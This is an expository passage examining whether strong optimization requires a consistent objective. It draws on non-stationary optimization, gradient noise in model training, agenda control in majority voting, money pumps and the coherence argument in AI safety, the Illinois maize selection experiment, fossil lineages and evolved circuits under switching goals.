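So far, the set of objectives and their average have stayed the same. If the objectives themselves keep changing, this limits how well any method can follow them. In *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013) consider someone who makes *T* successive choices, each before learning anything about the current objective. They measure the change between two successive objectives by the largest difference between their values at any point, and sum these changes over the run to get *V*. They compare the person's choices with those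 of a clairvoyant who picks the best option for each objective.

If *V* grows in proportion to *T*, no method can guarantee that its average shortfall will approach zero as the run gets longer. Some methods can if *V* grows more slowly than *T*, including one that restarts an ordinary learning procedure at intervals so that old objectives stop influencing it. For convex (bowl-shaped) objectives with noisy gradients, the best achievable shortfall per step is roughly proportional to the cube root of *V*/*T*, so halving it requires the objectives to change eight times more slowly. Neural networks don't have convex losses, but *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) extends the approach to non-convex problems, also assuming that the average change per step goes to zero.

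The alternating pulls break this condition because the objective changes by the same amount at every step. The theorem concerns the worst case, so somebody who knew the pattern could still move *x* in advance and have zero loss. But if a coin flip decides each target, the best anyone can do is leave *x* at 0, which gives an average loss of 1.

Ordinary training also breaks the condition, because the batches keep changing. It succeeds because developers compare it with the best single set of parameters for all the data, rather than the best parameters for each batch. For convex objectives, Besbes and colleagues point to earlier proofs that the average shortfall against the best fixed choice can go to zero however much the objectives change. They also show how much the two standards can differ. If the loss is *x*² for the first half of a run and *x*² − 2*x* for the second, the best fixed choice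 is 0.5. This isn't the best choice at any step, and its average loss is 0.25 higher than that of choosing the best *x* at each step.

Changing the objective often, as developers do to some extent when they replace a reward model between rounds of training, can therefore keep a system from fully satisfying any one objective. The system can still optimize the average of the objectives very strongly.

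### Whether the average counts as a consistent objective

Someone who believes that strong results require a consistent objective can accept all of this and still count gradient descent as a supporting case. The developers fixed the average loss for the whole run when they chose the data. On this view, the differences between batches are just errors in measuring that one objective.

This seems right for ordinary training. But every list of objectives has an average, so if "consistent" only means having an average, the claim is true by definition. No strongly optimized result could count against it, because one could always describe the result as the optimum of some average of whatever the steps were selected for. If two people pull *x* in opposite directions, for example, one can say that the consistent objective was wherever *x* settled, whether that was 0 or 0.5. The average also doesn't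 predict success. The runs with an η of 0.05 and 0.5 had exactly the same average objective, but only one of them got anywhere near its optimum.

To rescue the claim, its defenders need a test of consistency that they can apply without knowing how the run turned out. They could measure the agreement between steps, ρ, early in a run and check whether it is well above the random-walk threshold of about 1/*n*, where *n* is the total number of steps planned. If a run failed this test but still produced a strongly optimized result, the claim would be refuted.

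Developers already measure something close to this. The gradient noise scale is the variance of the gradients for individual examples, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. Two random batches of size *B* therefore have an agreement of about 1/(1 + noise scale/*B*). In the well-tuned language-model runs of Aach and colleagues, the noise scale ended up between 500,000 and a million tokens. At that scale, two passages of 1,000 tokens would have an agreement of only 0.001 to 0.002, and two batches of 131,000 tokens, the smallest in those runs, would have an agreement of 0.12 to 0.21. A run with batches that small takes about 153,000 steps, so 1/*n* is about 0.000007, and training passes the test by a huge margin. This supports a modest version of the necessity claim, that compounding needs a persistent shared component, but counts against the stronger version, that every step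 must have nearly the same objective.

The noise scale compares batches at one moment in training, so it can't show whether the agreement lasts. It also depends on the settings, and Aach and colleagues saw it vary almost tenfold with the learning rate. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) warns that using it to choose a batch size takes strong assumptions, though using it as a signal-to-noise ratio, as here, requires less. The result can also depend on when you measure. In the example of the two pulls, agreement is 1 at the start and −1 at the end, so checking only the last steps of a successful run would show only conflict.

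Low agreement between gradients doesn't guarantee that training on one objective will leave performance on another unchanged. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to prefer helpful answers and then to prefer harmless ones. The second stage removed 68.8% of the model's learned margin in favour of helpful answers, although the gradients of the two objectives were nearly at right angles. When the order was reversed, the second stage removed 23.6% of the margin learned in the first. With a different set of preference data, training for helpfulness strengthened an earlier preference for harmless answers. A usable test would therefore have to track the model's performance on each objective during the run, as well as the directions of the steps.

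## Majority votes and money pumps, where the steps go in a circle

Conflicting steps can also lead to an outcome that neither a random walk nor a compromise would reach, provided somebody else decides which options come up at each step. Majority voting is the clearest example. Suppose three partners are choosing among four plans for their office, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, and rank them as follows.

| Partner | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
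|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |
| Ben | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Cal | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |

Plan *y* is in force. Their manager, who has no vote, proposes *x*, and Ben and Cal vote for it over *y*. The manager then proposes *w*, and Ann and Cal vote for it over *x*. The manager then proposes *z*, and Ann and Ben vote for it over *w*. Each change passed two to one, yet all three partners prefer *y* to *z*. A fourth vote could restore *y* unanimously, and the circle could start again.

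Each partner ranks the options consistently, but a different pair of partners wins each vote, so the group as a whole has no consistent ranking. Each step is also as mild as a choice can be, because a vote picks between two options, which is at most one bit of selection.

The manager can make any of the four plans win by choosing the order in which they enter the voting. Voters first choose between two plans, then between the winner and a third, and then between the winner of that vote and the fourth.

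| Order of entry | Winners of the three votes | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, *w*, *z*, *y* | *w*, *z*, *y* | *y* |
| *w*, *z*, *y*, *x* | *z*, *y*, *x* | *x* |
| *z*, *y*, *x*, *w* | *y*, *x*, *w* | *w* |
| *y*, *x*, *w*, *z* | *x*, *w*, *z* | *z* |

*Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) uses the same pattern of preferences and gives the general rule. Suppose majority preferences run in a circle through a group of options, and each option in the group beats every option outside it. Then each option in the group wins under some order of voting. If the manager wants *z*, the result serves her objective completely, but no single vote does. Someone who inspected each vote separately would find three fair choices by three different majorities.

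Something like this happened in the US Congress in the 1950s, when Representative Powell proposed amending a bill for federal aid to schools so that states with segregated schools would get none. The amendment passed, but the amended bill failed. According to Miller's reconstruction, one majority preferred the amended bill to the original, another preferred no bill to the amended one, and a third would have preferred the original to no bill.

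### McKelvey's theorem

The partners had only four plans. An agenda-setter, the person who decides what comes to a vote and when, can do much more if policies vary continuously. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, treated policies as points in a space with at least two dimensions, such as rent and floor space. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to it. McKelvey proved that if every policy would lose a majority vote to some other policy, then a chain of majority votes leads from any point in the space to any other. This condition almost always holds with two or more dimensions.

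So an agenda-setter who knows the voters' ideal points can lead them to any outcome, as long as they choose the option they prefer in each vote between two. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey replaced the assumption about distance with a much weaker one, that preferences vary continuously and no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The chains still reach virtually every point, including points that every voter likes less than some alternative.

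A triangle shows how the chains work. Suppose three voters sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each 2 units from its centre, so that each side is 1 unit from the centre. The policy starts at the centre. The agenda-setter reflects it in one side of the triangle and proposes a point just short of the mirror image. The two voters at the ends of that side are as far from the image as from the current policy, so they will vote for the proposal, which is slightly closer to them. She then does the same with the second side, and then with the third.

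The policy is about 2 units from the centre after the first vote, 3.5 after the second, and 5.3 after the third. It started 2 units from each of the three voters and is now roughly 4, 5.3 and 7.2 units from them. Three majority votes have made all of them much worse off, and she can keep moving the policy outward for as long as she likes.

The three moves point 120 degrees apart, so their agreement, ρ, is −0.5, the lowest value possible for three steps. Three such moves of equal length would cancel exactly, but these don't because they are about 2, 4 and 8 units long. The result that opposed steps add up to nothing assumed steps of equal length, and the agenda-setter avoids the cancellation by making each move longer than the last.

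The agenda-setter gets her power from the disagreement between steps. If a single policy beat all the others, as it would if the voters agreed closely enough, she could not move them away from it. Giving successive steps different objectives therefore protects against strong optimization of a component they share, but it may help an outsider who chooses the options.

### What limits an agenda-setter

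Large, arbitrary swings in policy are rare in real legislatures, which the theorem's critics explain in several ways. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that such swings require an agenda-setter who knows every voter's preferences and voters who act on tiny differences. In the triangle, each majority votes for a policy barely better for it than the current one. If voters ignored small improvements, each move would have to be shorter.

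The outcome also depends on the rules of procedure. English-speaking parliaments normally put the status quo into the last vote, so nothing can win unless a majority prefers it directly to the status quo. Under that rule, with *y* in force, the manager could get the partners to adopt *x* but never *w* or *z*. Neither version of the school-aid bill could have passed under the same rule if members voted sincerely, because the amended version would always reach the last vote and lose to the status quo.

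Feld and colleagues also calculate how far one majority vote can move the policy. They call a line a median line if no more than half the voters' ideal points lie on either side of it. The yolk is the smallest circle that meets every median line, and in the triangle it is the inscribed circle, with a radius of 1. Its centre marks the middle of the electorate, and its size measures how far the voters are from having an unbeaten policy. No vote can move the policy more than two yolk radii farther from that centre, so if the radius is zero, no agenda can move the policy outward. But the agenda-setter can reach any policy nearer the centre in at most two votes. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small in large electorates, so that reaching an extreme outcome would take an impractically long series of votes, with proposals swinging wildly back and forth.

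Limiting the size of each change greatly reduces how far one vote can move the policy outward. Suppose the yolk has a radius of 1 and no proposal may differ from current policy by more than 6 units. One vote can then move the policy outward by at most 0.58 units from a distance of 10, and by at most 0.2 from a distance of 30, compared with an upper limit of 2 without the rule. Feld and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that in two dimensions such a rule would stop outward movement altogether at some distance. Smaller steps made it easier for conflicting objectives to add up in gradient descent, but they make it harder here because the agenda-setter relies on large moves to keep the steps from cancelling.

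How well voters can protect themselves by thinking ahead depends on whether the agenda-setter has to announce her proposals in advance. In 1984, Shepsle and Weingast showed that if she does, farsighted voters will never end up with an option that the status quo covers. One option covers another if it beats both that option and everything that option beats. Plan *z* beats only *w*, while *y* beats both *z* and *w*, so *y* covers *z*. If the manager must publish her agenda, the partners can therefore keep her from getting *z*. She can still get *w* by announcing a vote on *w* and then one on *x*. The partners realize that rejecting *w* would leave them with *x*, and Ann and Cal prefer *w* to *x*.

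But an agenda-setter who can choose each proposal after seeing the last result gets *z* after all. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) works through the partners' example with different labels. Everyone knows there are three rounds. The manager ranks the plans *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*, and in each round she proposes her favourite among the plans that a majority prefers to the current one. In the first round, she proposes *x*. The partners can work out that accepting *x* will lead to *w* and then *z*, while rejecting it will lead to *x* in the second round and *w* in the third. Ann and Ben prefer *z* to *w*, so they accept *x*, even though it is Ann's last choice.

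All three would be better off if they could keep *y*, but they can't because they have no way to make binding promises. If *y* were still in force in the last round, the manager would propose *x*, and Ben and Cal would vote for it.

Ali and colleagues prove that the agenda-setter always gets her favourite policy after enough rounds if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when policies vary in three or more dimensions. The result also depends on a known last round. Earlier studies of negotiations that could go on indefinitely found that the chance to reopen any decision severely limits the agenda-setter.

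Experiments suggest that people are partly vulnerable to agenda control. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, began with a vote in their own flying club on which aircraft to own, then ran laboratory experiments. They concluded that the club's decision was no accident and that controlling the agenda alone can sometimes control a group's choice, but they did not claim to know how widely this holds.

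In *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, Bianco, Lynch and colleagues (2008) ran experiments with groups of five and of 35. The outcomes were overwhelmingly in or near the uncovered set, which contains the policies that no other policy covers and tends to lie near the middle of the electorate. When the voters' preferences changed, the outcomes moved with the set. Majorities still overturned one another's choices within it. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committee members traded votes, and chairs who controlled the order of proposals used it to their own advantage. The other members did little to punish them, because the chairs were also more likely than other members to return a favour.

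The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the theorem might suggest. Whoever controls the agenda has real influence, but can take a group to an extreme outcome only with good information, freedom to make large changes, and voters who can't keep an agreement.

### Money pumps

A single agent can also go in circles, in what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers *x* to *y*, *w* to *x*, *z* to *w*, and *y* to *z*, as the partners' majorities do, and will pay a dollar each time to trade for something it prefers. It starts with *y*. A trader gives it *x* for *y* and a dollar, then *w* for *x* and a dollar, then *z* for *w* and a dollar, and then *y* for *z* and a dollar. The agent now has *y* again and is four dollars poorer, and after 100 such trades it will have *y* and be 100 dollars poorer.

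If we draw the four trades as the sides of a square, their average agreement is −1/3, and the agent's position returns to where it began. The trader has the same objective at every step, and only the trader's money accumulates.

An agent that looks ahead might refuse the first trade, but foresight doesn't always help. The reasoning about the three rounds of voting used only the group's choices between pairs of final outcomes, so it also applies to a single agent whose preferences match the majorities. If the manager offered this agent three swaps, it would foresee everything and still go from *y* to *z*, which it likes less.

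### The coherence argument and its critics

Some AI safety researchers argue from money pumps that the more capable an agent is, the more it will act as though it were maximizing one utility function. The best-known statement of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which LessWrong lists among the main posts on the subject. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and an agent maximizes expected utility if it always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average of these numbers. These researchers claim that any agent whose choices don't fit this description will sometimes pick a course of action that is worse by its own standards than another it could have taken. They expect capable agents to tend to notice such losses and remove the cause, or to lose out to agents that do.

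If this is right, conflicts between mild choices protect only temporarily against strong optimization. A system that wastes effort undoing its own work would, as it improved, turn into one whose steps all serve the same objective.

Elliott Thornley disputes the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that none of the theorems people cite shows that an agent must either maximize expected utility or risk such a loss. The most famous of them, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. It doesn't prove that anything bad will happen to an agent that fails to meet the conditions. The money pump is a separate argument, and it supports only the condition that preferences shouldn't run in a circle.

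Thornley's main target is another condition, completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Many people's preferences seem to be incomplete. Someone may be unable to rank a job in Lisbon against one in Oslo, and still be unable to rank them after the Lisbon employer cuts the salary by 100 dollars. If she had been exactly indifferent at first, the cut would have made her prefer Oslo.

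A gap like this seems to allow a pump, but she can avoid it by never choosing an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Without that rule, she could give up the Lisbon job for the Oslo one, since she doesn't prefer Lisbon, and then give up Oslo for the Lisbon job at the lower salary, since she doesn't prefer Oslo. She would have lost 100 dollars without ever choosing against a preference. With the rule, she refuses Lisbon at the lower salary because she has already turned it down at full pay. She has to remember what she turned down, but she doesn't need to rank Lisbon against Oslo.

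The rule arguably fills in her preferences as she goes, because after the first swap she acts as if Oslo were better than Lisbon at the lower salary. But the ranking she ends up acting on depends on the order of the offers, so whoever makes them could influence where she ends up. This falls short of the single objective we would expect from the coherence argument.

Two commenters on Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* were not persuaded. One said the case needed stronger arguments against completeness, and against other ways of showing that an incoherent agent exposes itself to certain loss. The other defended Yudkowsky's looser definition, under which a coherence theorem shows only that avoiding a particular kind of self-inflicted harm goes with a particular kind of consistency. Many coherence theorems exist under that definition. But together they don't show that capable agents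 will maximize one utility function, unless someone also shows that capable agents must avoid every kind of harm involved.

A different reply accepts the conclusion but denies that it tells us anything. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can score entire histories of the world. One such function gives 1 to the history in which the agent does exactly what it does, and 0 to every other history. Under this kind of function, an agent that keeps paying to trade in a circle counts as a perfect maximizer, and so does a rock. Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* is the standard statement of this objection. The claim that an agent maximizes some utility function therefore fits every possible result, as does the claim that conflicting training objectives always have an average.

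Defenders of the coherence argument can answer by restricting what the utility function may score. For example, if it may depend only on what the agent owns at the end, then paying to go in a circle is a mistake. But the argument then applies only to agents that care about such things, so we have to know what an agent cares about before we can call its choices wasteful. Someone who enjoys trading, for instance, may think an afternoon at the market is worth four dollars.

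The argument still holds for waste, because steps that undo one another use up money, time or effort that an agent may need for something else. How much this hurts the agent depends on its surroundings. A shopper whose preferences among four brands of coffee run in a circle loses nothing if nobody offers to swap them for a fee, but a trader who finds out about the circle can charge the shopper for one swap after another. The waste can also hurt without an exploiter if the task is hard. An agent that has 100 steps available and spends 20 of them undoing 20 others makes only 60 steps of progress, so it can finish a job that takes 60 steps but not one that takes 70.

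This gives capable agents a reason to remove conflicts that lead to losses. The reason may be strong on long tasks, but we need experiments to find out whether such tasks push agents toward a lasting goal. Agents can sometimes remove a conflict without adopting a single goal. The agent in the money pump could keep its circular preferences but refuse to pay for anything it has already given up, which would limit its loss to three dollars.

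## Maize breeding, fossil lineages and evolved circuits under changing selection

The agenda-setter and the trader got their way by deciding which options came up. A plant breeder can choose only among the plants that grow, but she can apply the same standard every year. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the University of Illinois, began an experiment to find out whether selecting this way would change the composition of maize kernels. It was still running in 2017, after 116 rounds of selection.

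### The Illinois maize lines

Hopkins began with 163 ears of a variety called Burr's White. He founded four lines, using the 24 ears with the most oil, the 24 with the most protein, and the 12 with the least of each (Heller, 2018, *Phenotypic Response to Selection for Protein in Maize Kernels*). After that, each line had one objective: high oil, low oil, high protein or low protein. In most years the breeders analysed individual ears, kept about one in five (most recently 12 out of 60), and grew the next generation from the kernels of those ears (Dudley, 2007, *From Means to QTL*).

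Keeping the best fifth of the ears amounts to 2.3 bits of selection, which is milder than choosing the best of ten. If the ears' quality is normally distributed, the chosen ones are on average about 1.4 standard deviations better than their generation as a whole. Their offspring keep only part of that advantage, which was about half in the first nine generations of the two oil lines.

The table gives oil or protein as a percentage of the kernel. The values for 1896 and 1947 come from *Illinois chemical strains*, a report in a maize newsletter, and the later values come from *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*.

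| Line | 1896 | 1947, after 48 generations | After about 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High oil | 4.7 | 13.5 | 20 |
| Low oil | 4.7 | 0.8 | 1 |
| High protein | 10.9 | 19.2 | 32 |
| Low protein | 10.9 | 5.1 | 4 |

The exact figures vary with the field and the year. In trials that Dudley reports, for example, the high-protein line had 26.9% protein at generation 99. But the selected lines are still extreme. By generation 61, the gap between the two oil lines was already 34 times the phenotypic standard error of the original population, and the averages of the selected lines were outside the range of all unselected maize.

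Consistent selection in one direction accounts for most of this. The high-oil line gained about 0.15 percentage points per generation. If the breeders had tossed a coin every year to decide whether to select for more oil or less, 100 steps of that size would typically have left the line about 1.5 points from where it started. For comparison, ears of the original variety ranged from 4% to 6% oil.

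Good moves never became scarcer in the model of a hundred choices, but they easily could have in maize, because selection uses up the genetic variation it works on. Dudley's explanation for the continued progress is that a great many genes affect each trait and that the favourable versions were rare at first. An estimate at generation 90 was that 69 genes separated the two oil lines and that the high-oil versions had made up about 22% of the copies in Burr's White. If plants inherited these genes independently, about one pollen grain in 10⁴⁵ would have carried the high-oil version of all 69, far too few for any single search of a maize field to find one. Repeated selection could approach that combination because each round of crossing brought together favourable versions from different parents, producing ears better than any in the generation before. Later genetic mapping fits this account.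 According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil, and none accounted for more than 2% of it.

Dudley also suggests that genes with no effect in the original plants may have begun to matter as the rest of the genome changed, and that new mutations may have helped. After the breeders started using nitrogen fertilizer in generation 53, the high-protein line's yearly gain rose from 0.14 to 0.26 percentage points.

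Neither low line made progress after generation 76, and both germinated poorly by the end. Dudley wrote in 2007 that the high lines had not reached a limit, but Heller's longer record makes this doubtful for protein. The high-protein line's yearly average shows no upward trend from 1978 to 2017, although its ears still vary as much as ever. The high-oil line had 21.8% oil in 2000 and 20.6% in 2010, when the breeders stopped growing it.

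The experiment is also a case of Goodhart's law. One reason for wanting more protein was to improve food and animal feed, and the percentage of protein in the kernel was a proxy for that. Most of the added protein consists of zeins, storage proteins that lack lysine, an amino acid essential to people and livestock. *Proteome balancing of the maize seed for higher nutritional value* reports that the high-protein line has relatively less lysine than normal maize. Its kernels are also small and low in starch, which raises the percentage of protein without adding protein. When Heller measured the total nitrogen in each plant's kernels in 2015, as a guide to total protein, the 30 plants with the most all came from a different line. Choosing 12 ears out of 60 in a single year could not have changed the kernels this much.

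### What happened when the breeders turned round

In 1948 the breeders split each line in two. They kept selecting one part as before and selected the other in the opposite direction, to see whether any useful variation was left.

The high-protein line still had plenty of heritable variation after 48 generations of selection for more protein. When breeders began selecting part of it for less protein, the reversed line's protein content no longer overlapped with that of the original line after 12 generations. After 31 generations, it was nearly as low as that of the line bred for low protein since 1896.

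The 31 downward selections more than undid the 48 upward ones because the downward steps were larger, averaging about 0.46 percentage points against 0.17 on the way up. One likely reason is that selection for high protein had widened the spread in protein among ears, so the lowest fifth was further below the average. Selection for low protein had narrowed the spread, which may explain why the low-protein line reversed more slowly. After reversal, it rose by about 0.18 points per generation, and by 2015 it had 17.6% protein, well above the 10.9% of the original maize.

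The breeders also reversed the direction of selection twice in one line. They selected for less oil in part of the high-oil line for seven generations, then took some of those plants and selected for more oil again. This produced another high-oil line.

Selection for lower protein still works after a hundred generations of selection for higher protein, though the evidence is less clear. The breeders started two new reversed lines from the high-protein maize of 2001. In 2015 one had 24.8% protein, compared with 26.8% for the high-protein line grown that year. The other had fallen to 13.7%, but Heller's genetic analysis suggests it may have crossed by accident with the older reversed line.

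The original experiment had only one line for each direction of selection, and by generation 17 every ear in a line descended from a single founding ear on its mother's side. In such small populations, chance alone can change which genes are common. But chance seems unlikely to explain the main results, because the lines changed direction when the breeders changed the direction of selection.

### Fossil lineages

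Nobody fixes the target of natural selection. In *The Relative Importance of Directional Change, Random Walks, and Stasis in the Evolution of Fossil Lineages* (2007), the palaeontologist Gene Hunt tested how often a trait in a fossil lineage nonetheless changes as steadily as the oil content of an Illinois maize line. He used traits such as shell size or shape, measured in fossils from successive layers of rock.

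Hunt compared three models of each sequence. *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* describes the directional model, in which each evolutionary step is drawn from a normal distribution with a given average and variance. The average step is positive if the trait tends to increase and negative if it tends to decrease. The random walk model is the same except that the average step is zero. In the stasis model, the trait fluctuates around a fixed value.

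The directional model fitted best in only 5% of more than 250 sequences. The rest were split almost equally between random walks and stasis. A later review, *Approaches to Macroevolution*, likewise describes sustained directional change as the least frequent pattern. It adds that rates of change usually fall between those of a random walk and stasis, but closer to stasis.

This could mean that the target of natural selection rarely stays the same for long. But the shape of a sequence is weak evidence about the selection that produced it, because selection toward a constant target can produce any of the three patterns.

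We would expect stasis if the target stayed still and the population had already reached it. Selection would then correct chance departures in either direction, as the toxicologist's trials did once her dose was close to the right one. Selection in the Illinois lines had no such endpoint, because the breeders always wanted more oil in some lines and less in others.

A weak, steady pressure can also look like a random walk because, like the small shared component in the model of a hundred choices, it needs many steps before its effect exceeds the random variation. *Through Time and Across Traits*, which reviews explanations of human evolution, makes the same point about fossil series. If a steady pressure is weak compared with the variation between steps, the series will look like noise over a short period and like a trend over a longer one.

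The classification also depends on where a sequence begins and ends. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* finds four phases of stasis and directional change in the line from *Australopithecus* to modern humans, so a single label for the whole series would hide the differences between phases.

### Does selection in the wild keep changing direction?

Biologists can study what selection favours more directly in living populations. For example, they might measure the beaks of a few hundred birds and record which birds survive the winter. If the survivors have deeper beaks on average than the birds that died, selection favoured deep beaks that year.

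In *It's About Time* (2009), Siepielski, DiBattista and Carlson collected thousands of such estimates from studies lasting more than one season. Selection often varied considerably in strength from year to year, and it frequently changed direction. They warned that sampling error might exaggerate this variation. If the reversals are real, they would undo much of one year's evolution in another, as in the reversed maize.

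In 2012 Morrissey and Hadfield reanalysed the data in *Directional Selection in Temporally Replicated Studies Is Remarkably Consistent*, using a method that separates real changes in selection from measurement error. They concluded that selection had been largely constant in strength and direction.

Records in which selection seems to change direction could reflect either real reversals or steady selection measured with error. Suppose selection favours deep beaks with a true strength of 0.1 every year, and each year's estimate has a standard error of 0.15 because the sample is small. About one estimate in four will then be negative. In a 20-year study, about five years will seem to show selection for shallow beaks, and the apparent direction will change between about 38% of successive years. The average over all 20 years has a standard error of only 0.034, so it would reveal the steady pressure.

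One can correct for this by subtracting the variance due to error from the variance of the estimates, which leaves the real variance. If the yearly estimates have a standard deviation of 0.15 and the standard error is also 0.15, there is no real variation. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.18 instead, the real variation has a standard deviation of about 0.1. With an average strength of 0.1, that would be enough for selection to change direction in some years.

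Morrissey and Hadfield showed that sampling error can produce a record full of reversals even when selection is constant. This doesn't prove that selection in the wild is constant. They thought that variation over time could still be important, and that there were good reasons why the available data might not show it. Noisy samples also make the agreement between steps, ρ, look lower than it is, so a process looks less able to accumulate optimization.

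### Circuits whose goal keeps switching

In computer simulations published in 2007, Nadav Kashtan, Elad Noor and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits toward a goal. The circuits often reached it sooner if the goal kept changing, whereas a changing goal was an obstacle in the earlier cases.

Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, describe the set-up in detail. Each circuit consists of NAND gates, which output 0 if both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. A string of bits, the circuit's genome, specifies how the gates connect. A circuit has four inputs, *x*, *y*, *w* and *z*, and one output. Its fitness is the fraction of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gives the right output. The program starts with random genomes, then makes random mutations and selects the fitter circuits in each generation.

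Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, give this pair of goals as an example:

- (*x* XOR *y*) AND (*w* XOR *z*)
- (*x* XOR *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*)

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Both goals therefore require a circuit to compute whether *x* differs from *y* and whether *w* differs from *z*. The circuit should output true if both pairs differ under the first goal, or if at least one does under the second. The program switched between the goals every 20 generations.

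These goals are similar in their intermediate steps, but their outputs show no relation. They require the same output for 8 of the 16 combinations and opposite outputs for the other 8, so a perfect circuit for one does no better than chance on the other.

With a fixed goal, evolution typically produced a compact circuit, with ten gates in this example, that had no separate parts for the two XORs. With switching goals, it typically produced an 11-gate circuit with three parts. Two parts computed the XORs, and the third combined their results. When the goal switched, only a few connections in the third part had to change.

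The researchers measured the speed-up by dividing the number of generations needed to solve a fixed goal by the number needed when that goal alternated with related ones. The speed-up grew with the difficulty of the goal, roughly as the fixed-goal time raised to the power 0.7. If one goal takes ten times as long as another when both are fixed, its speed-up is about five times as large, so with switching it takes only about twice as long.

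### Why switching helps

Kashtan and colleagues explain the effect with a model that can be solved exactly. In its smallest version, a system multiplies two inputs by two numbers, *a* and *b*, and adds the results. The first goal is to output 1 when both inputs are 1, which requires *a* + *b* = 1. The second goal is to output 1 when the inputs are 1 and −1, which requires *a* − *b* = 1. Each goal has infinitely many solutions, but only *a* = 1, *b* = 0 satisfies both.

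Fitness falls with the square of the error. It also falls by ε(*a*² + *b*²), where ε is small, because making biological parts takes resources. Evolution always changes *a* and *b* in the direction that raises fitness fastest.

Suppose *a* starts at 0 and *b* at 3. Under the first goal, the system moves quickly to the nearest solution, *a* = −1, *b* = 2. The error is now zero, so only the small penalty has any effect. It moves the system along the line of solutions toward the one with the lowest penalty, where *a* and *b* are both 1/2. If ε is 0.01, this movement is about 200 times slower than the first.

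If the goal switches instead, the system is far from a solution, since *a* − *b* is −3 and should be 1. Fitness now rises steeply toward *a* = 1, *b* = 0, and the system goes straight there. The next switch hardly moves it, because it already satisfies both goals. A region nearly flat under one goal is steep under the other, so switching keeps the system from getting stuck there.

The endpoint is suboptimal for both goals. Its cost is twice the minimum for solving the first goal, just as the circuits that evolved under switching goals needed an extra gate. When the switching stops, the system slowly returns to the lowest-cost solution for whichever goal remains.

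The model only partly explains the circuit results. Even with a fixed goal, the system found a correct answer quickly, and only reducing the cost was slow. In the circuits, finding any correct answer was the hard part, because evolution can spend many generations on plateaus where no single mutation helps. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks such a complex fitness landscape, and they expect that including one would increase the advantage of switching goals.

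### Goals that share nothing

Almost any two goals have a common solution when the system has only two numbers, but this is no longer true with more. With three inputs and two requirements per goal, for example, the solutions to each goal form a line in three-dimensional space, and two random lines will almost certainly not meet. The system then moves back and forth near where the lines are closest, which is usually a poor solution to both goals. Kashtan and colleagues call this "confusion". It resembles the single parameter that ended up between two opposing targets during gradient descent.

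The circuits behaved similarly. Switching between randomly chosen goals usually led to confusion and rarely sped up evolution. Parter and colleagues also tested circuits that had already evolved under related goals. When the goal changed to one these circuits had met before, they often adapted within a single generation, with one or two mutations, while circuits evolved under a fixed goal took about a dozen times as long. The circuits evolved under related goals also adapted rapidly to new combinations of familiar sub-goals. Their advantage disappeared when the new goal was picked at random, and they were sometimes slower than the fixed-goal circuits.

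A simulation of microbes gives some idea of how closely related two goals must be for evolving toward one to help with the other. In *Guided evolution of in silico microbial populations in complex environments*, Mozhayskiy and Tagkopoulos (2012) simulated populations that had to use two signals to predict when food would appear. In the hardest environment, food followed an XOR of the signals (one or the other, but not both). Populations that started there took an average of 5,241 epochs (full cycles of signals and food) to evolve a good response, and only 26 of 64 succeeded. Populations that first evolved where food followed an OR of the signals (either or both), a similar but easier pattern, took 1,389 epochs for both stages together, and about two-thirds succeeded.

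A weakly related first stage slowed evolution. Populations starting from scratch reached the OR response in about 1,200 epochs, but those that had first adapted to an AND pattern took more than 4,000. The timing of food in the two environments had a correlation of only 0.09. Adapting to the AND pattern left populations with a mediocre response to the OR pattern that small changes could not improve. A strongly opposed first stage did not slow evolution in these simulations, because poorly adapted populations soon died out.

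Other work limits how far these results apply. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated hosts and parasites coevolved, but the hosts' gene networks never became more modular, whether all of the target alternated or only half of it. Evidence from real organisms is indirect. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) compared 117 species of bacteria and found more modular metabolisms in those from more variable habitats. The correlation was 0.63, but adjusting for network size reduced it to 0.24. A correlation between species also can't show that changing habitats caused the modularity.

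The two XORs that both goals required could count as a single target, which would fit the view that strong results need one. That shared target helps explain why unrelated goals fail, but not why switching beat a fixed goal, which required the same two XORs in every generation and had a ρ of 1. In the model of a hundred choices, more agreement always meant more progress, but that model had no flat regions or dead ends. Where a search can get stuck, some disagreement between steps can help it, if one solution, or a few similar ones, can serve all the goals.

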